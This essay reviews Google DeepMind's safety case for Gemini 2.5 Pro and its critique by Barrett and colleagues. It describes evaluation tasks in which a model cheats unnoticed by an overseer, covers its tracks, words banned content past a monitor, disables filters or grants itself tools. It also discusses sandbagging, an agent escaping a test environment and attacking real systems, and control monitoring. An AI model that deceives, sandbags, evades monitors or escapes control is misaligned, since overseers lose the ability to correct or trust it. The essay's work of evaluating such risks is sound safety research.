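Google DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and gave the model 50 attempts at each. In the stealth tests, the model must achieve a devious goal without arousing suspicion. In one, it handles customer-support requests and can resolve more of them by cheating, as long as an overseer doesn't notice. In many of the awareness tests, the model must realise that its own settings are preventing it from doing its task. For example, it may have to turn off a filter for swear words before it can write an angry email.

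By Google DeepMind's count, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. Its best awareness result was a 42% success rate on a test that required it to give itself access to more tools. It failed every attempt at eight of the eleven awareness tests, although 50 failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of almost 6%.

The stealth results were more mixed. The model succeeded about 44% of the time at sabotaging a person's decision and about 35% of the time on the Oversight Pattern test, which was similar to human performance. It rarely succeeded on the other three tests. Matching the people who took the tests isn't the same as matching the stealthiest humans, but it makes the safety case depend more on the awareness results.

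Google DeepMind concluded from these tests that it could still rule out the model significantly undermining human control, so the model had not reached the relevant level in its safety framework. An outside group that tested an early version for scheming also judged it not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. The group designed its own tests, so its finding is useful support for Google DeepMind's conclusion.

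### The doubts Google DeepMind listed

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters for this safety case and mark the ten that Google DeepMind had already noted. Five of those ten concern the causal premise about stealth. A model might have another superhuman ability, such as writing code that reviewers can't follow, that lets it do harm without alerting anyone. It might act too fast for people to intervene, or get so many more opportunities than a human employee that it needs less stealth. People might also supervise AI less closely than they supervise employees, and companies have a financial incentive to let this happen.

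The other five concern the tests. The stealth tasks and the awareness tasks may each be too hard or too specific. Google DeepMind had only a few, noisy human results to compare with the model's. Scores on both sets of tests may also understate what the model can do. Better scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools, might raise them, or the model might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

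*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. This is a serious problem for any argument from inability, which relies on low scores. In one early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try again.

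Barnett and Thiergart think this matters less for misuse, where testers only need to get more out of a model than attackers can. A model acting on its own could use any ability it has, including ones testers missed. A safety case about scheming therefore needs better tests than one about misuse.

Barrett and colleagues fairly object that Google DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, though proof that a model isn't sandbagging would be too much to ask for. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on some tests a third to almost half of the time. That would be odd for a model trying to look harmless, so it counts somewhat against sandbagging, but a model could hide only the abilities it thought mattered most.

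### Narrow claims and deployment claims

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They used a method from safety engineering called Assurance 2.0, which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the case's conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then checked its logic and sources, worked out their own routes to severe harm, and wrote arguments against it. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards its own product.

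Most usefully, the reviewers separated three questions about a test score: whether the tests measure the ability in question (proxy validity), whether the model really did badly on them (performance), and whether the result also holds in deployment (transfer). They weighed the evidence on each using likelihood-ratio reasoning, but gave their verdicts in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

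| Claim | Support for the stealth claim | Support for the awareness claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on them | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Two of the stealth tests provided most of the support for the safety case. In one, the model must cover its tracks after doing something forbidden, and in the other it must word banned content so that a monitor misses it. The reviewers gave less weight to a long test of strategic rule-breaking, because a model could fail it through poor planning. They thought the test of sabotaging a person's decision measured persuasion more than stealth.

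The awareness tests overlap heavily. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without awareness would fail such a test 95% of the time, and a model with awareness but poor technical skills would fail 60% of the time. One failure would then favour lack of awareness over poor skills by a factor of about 1.6, and nine independent failures would favour it by a factor of more than 60. But if the nine tests always gave the same result, nine failures would be no stronger evidence than one.

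Barrett and colleagues also object that the awareness tests measure what a model does rather than what it knows. This objection is less damaging, because a model that understands its situation but can't act on that understanding is no threat. It matters only if the model could have acted and chose not to, which is the sandbagging objection again.

The weak verdicts on deployment mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores would be only slightly more surprising if it had the dangerous abilities than if it lacked them. They don't mean that it had them. Google DeepMind chose its tasks deliberately rather than at random, so no formula connects the scores to a rate in deployment. The connection depends on whether the same underlying ability explains performance in both the tests and deployment, and the reviewers found little evidence that it does.

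### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers' most original work is on the causal premise. The safety case supports the need for top human-level stealth by comparing models to employees. According to the safety case, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Its diagram labels the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

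They offer two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change that nobody had tried to hide got through ordinary controls and reached a system where one error could do enormous damage.

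CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. Google DeepMind's case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. Both events were accidents, whereas the premise is about a model that means to cause harm. A saboteur would have to make a harmful change look like an honest mistake, but this might not take exceptional skill, since honest mistakes did get through. The CrowdStrike example is good evidence that the required level of stealth is too high, though it doesn't show that a saboteur would need none.

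The premise that severe harm requires situational awareness has a similar weakness. The case cites two works as expert consensus for this, but one of them also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness, such as reward hacking.

A company can also give a model knowledge or access that it lacks. An engineer might put sensitive documents about the internal network into a prompt, or give an agent far more access than its task needs. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests an agent in an environment with a privileged account and an open internet connection, and the agent escapes. This closely resembles the faulty test environments that Anthropic discovered three months later. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated, so it did harm partly because it misjudged its situation. The reported harm was far below the reviewers' threshold,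 but the case is a strong reason not to treat poor situational awareness as a safeguard.

The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. This would help with a model that has only one of them, but it wouldn't fully fix the problem, because some of the reviewers' own scenarios require neither. It would be more honest to narrow the claim to harm through scheming, which is mostly what the text discusses. According to the case's diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and the counter-examples weaken this broad claim much more than the narrow one.

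### What counts as "internal deployment"?

Google DeepMind says the case applies to internal deployment, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell what internal deployment includes. The term might mean a few research teams at Google DeepMind, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The case also doesn't specify which tasks the model would do, what it could access, or who would check its work.

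The undefined target population weakens both kinds of reasoning in the safety case. Nobody can judge whether sixteen tasks represent the model's work without knowing what that work is. The causal premise also depends on the deployment, because a model needs more stealth when people watch it more closely. A model that summarises documents and one that edits Chrome's code could have identical test scores but pose very different risks.

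The system under test is also unclear. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic deployment, with eleven components including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, and argued that the tests examine only the language model. That criticism is slightly unfair, because Google DeepMind gave the model scaffolding to help it plan. But most of the awareness tests took place in single sessions, so they would miss anything a deployed agent learned gradually through its memory.

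The case covers "immediate successors" for up to four months, but does not specify a measurable sign that it has expired. Developers are also trying to build some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe, because agents are more useful when they can understand their surroundings, plan, and anticipate what people think. GPT-5.2 could later recognise nearly all of OpenAI's conventional tests. Recognising tests is only one part of situational awareness, but a safety case that relied on a lack of situational awareness would be hard to make for such a model.

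### A safety case or a research exercise?

A defender could reply that Google DeepMind never offered the case as a full justification for deployment. The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible flaws, and say they could not tell whether Google used it to make a decision. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, so the public had the model before the case appeared. In the safety framework it published that September, Google called its approach to misalignment exploratory.

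However, Google cited the case in the model's published documentation and used the same tests to conclude that the model had not reached a dangerous level. The company may also have had the results before it published them. The evidence doesn't show which role the case played.

The reply answers some of the criticism. Barrett and colleagues fault the case for lacking a hazard log, numerical targets for reducing risk, and other documents that aviation or nuclear regulators would expect. It is reasonable to demand these from a company deciding whether to deploy a system, but not from a research paper. The reviewers also had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist.

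The objections to the causal premise and the tests, unlike the others, concern whether the conclusion follows. CrowdStrike's update is still a counter-example even if the paper is described as research, and listing a defeater doesn't remove it. Google DeepMind said its conclusion would hold for the near future despite the defeaters, but did not say how likely each defeater was or why the remaining risk was acceptable.

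### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Six months before the case appeared, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed in *Declare and Justify* that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and to submit the justifications to outside experts. For existing models, the main assumptions are that the developer has thought of every route to harm, that a model that fails the tests would also fail at the dangerous task, and that the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. Google DeepMind stated many of its assumptions but did not justify them well enough to satisfy its reviewers.

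Barnett and Thiergart want developers to stop building high-risk systems if they can't justify their assumptions. They also say that nobody currently knows how to show that tests have brought out everything a model could do on its own. Taken literally, their rule would therefore halt such development for now. More modestly, they advise drawing no conclusions beyond the specific tests when the assumptions lack support. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, following that advice would leave only the narrow claims that Barrett and colleagues found moderately supported.

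Claims about future models need more assumptions. Google sets its warning thresholds well below the levels it considers dangerous, and expects that if a model stays below them, no dangerous successor will appear before the next round of tests. Barnett and Thiergart reply that no method can predict the size of the gap between a warning sign and a dangerous ability, and the two might even appear at once.

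### Evidence from development and from use

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that safety cases for advanced AI start too late, and that they typically argue a finished model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. Engineers trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its design as well as its test flights. They want AI developers to identify hazards at the start, record what they did about each one during training, and continue this work until they retire the system.

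Barrett and colleagues similarly call for evidence about the developer's processes. Outsiders need to know, for instance, how the company controls changes to a model after testing it, whether the model could have tampered with the software that tests it, and whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a release.

Good records would have helped with some of the failures described earlier. Anthropic, for example, had left out training tasks that rewarded Mythos 5 for respecting boundaries. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because aircraft engineers know how a design decision affects the risk of a crash, and nobody has comparable knowledge about training a language model. A complete record of training decisions would show that the developer had been careful, but not how much safer each decision made the model.

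Once a system is in use, monitoring provides evidence from the deployment itself, which avoids the extrapolator's circle. Yet Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed connected a safety case's claims to monitoring after release and to decisions based on it. Barrett and colleagues propose adding a list of events that require a new assessment, such as an update to the model, a jump in its abilities or a wider deployment.

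Google DeepMind has since started to rely on monitoring as well. It says it checks the reasoning and actions of its later model, Gemini 4 Argon, for signs of misalignment and stops the model when necessary. Monitoring supports a different kind of safety case, which Lee and colleagues call a control argument. The developer can accept that the model is capable of serious harm, but has to show that its safeguards would prevent that harm.

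A control argument needs its own tests, such as planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. The result would still depend on how well the model can hide what it is doing, so the stealth tests would remain useful, preferably with the real monitor instead of a simulated one.
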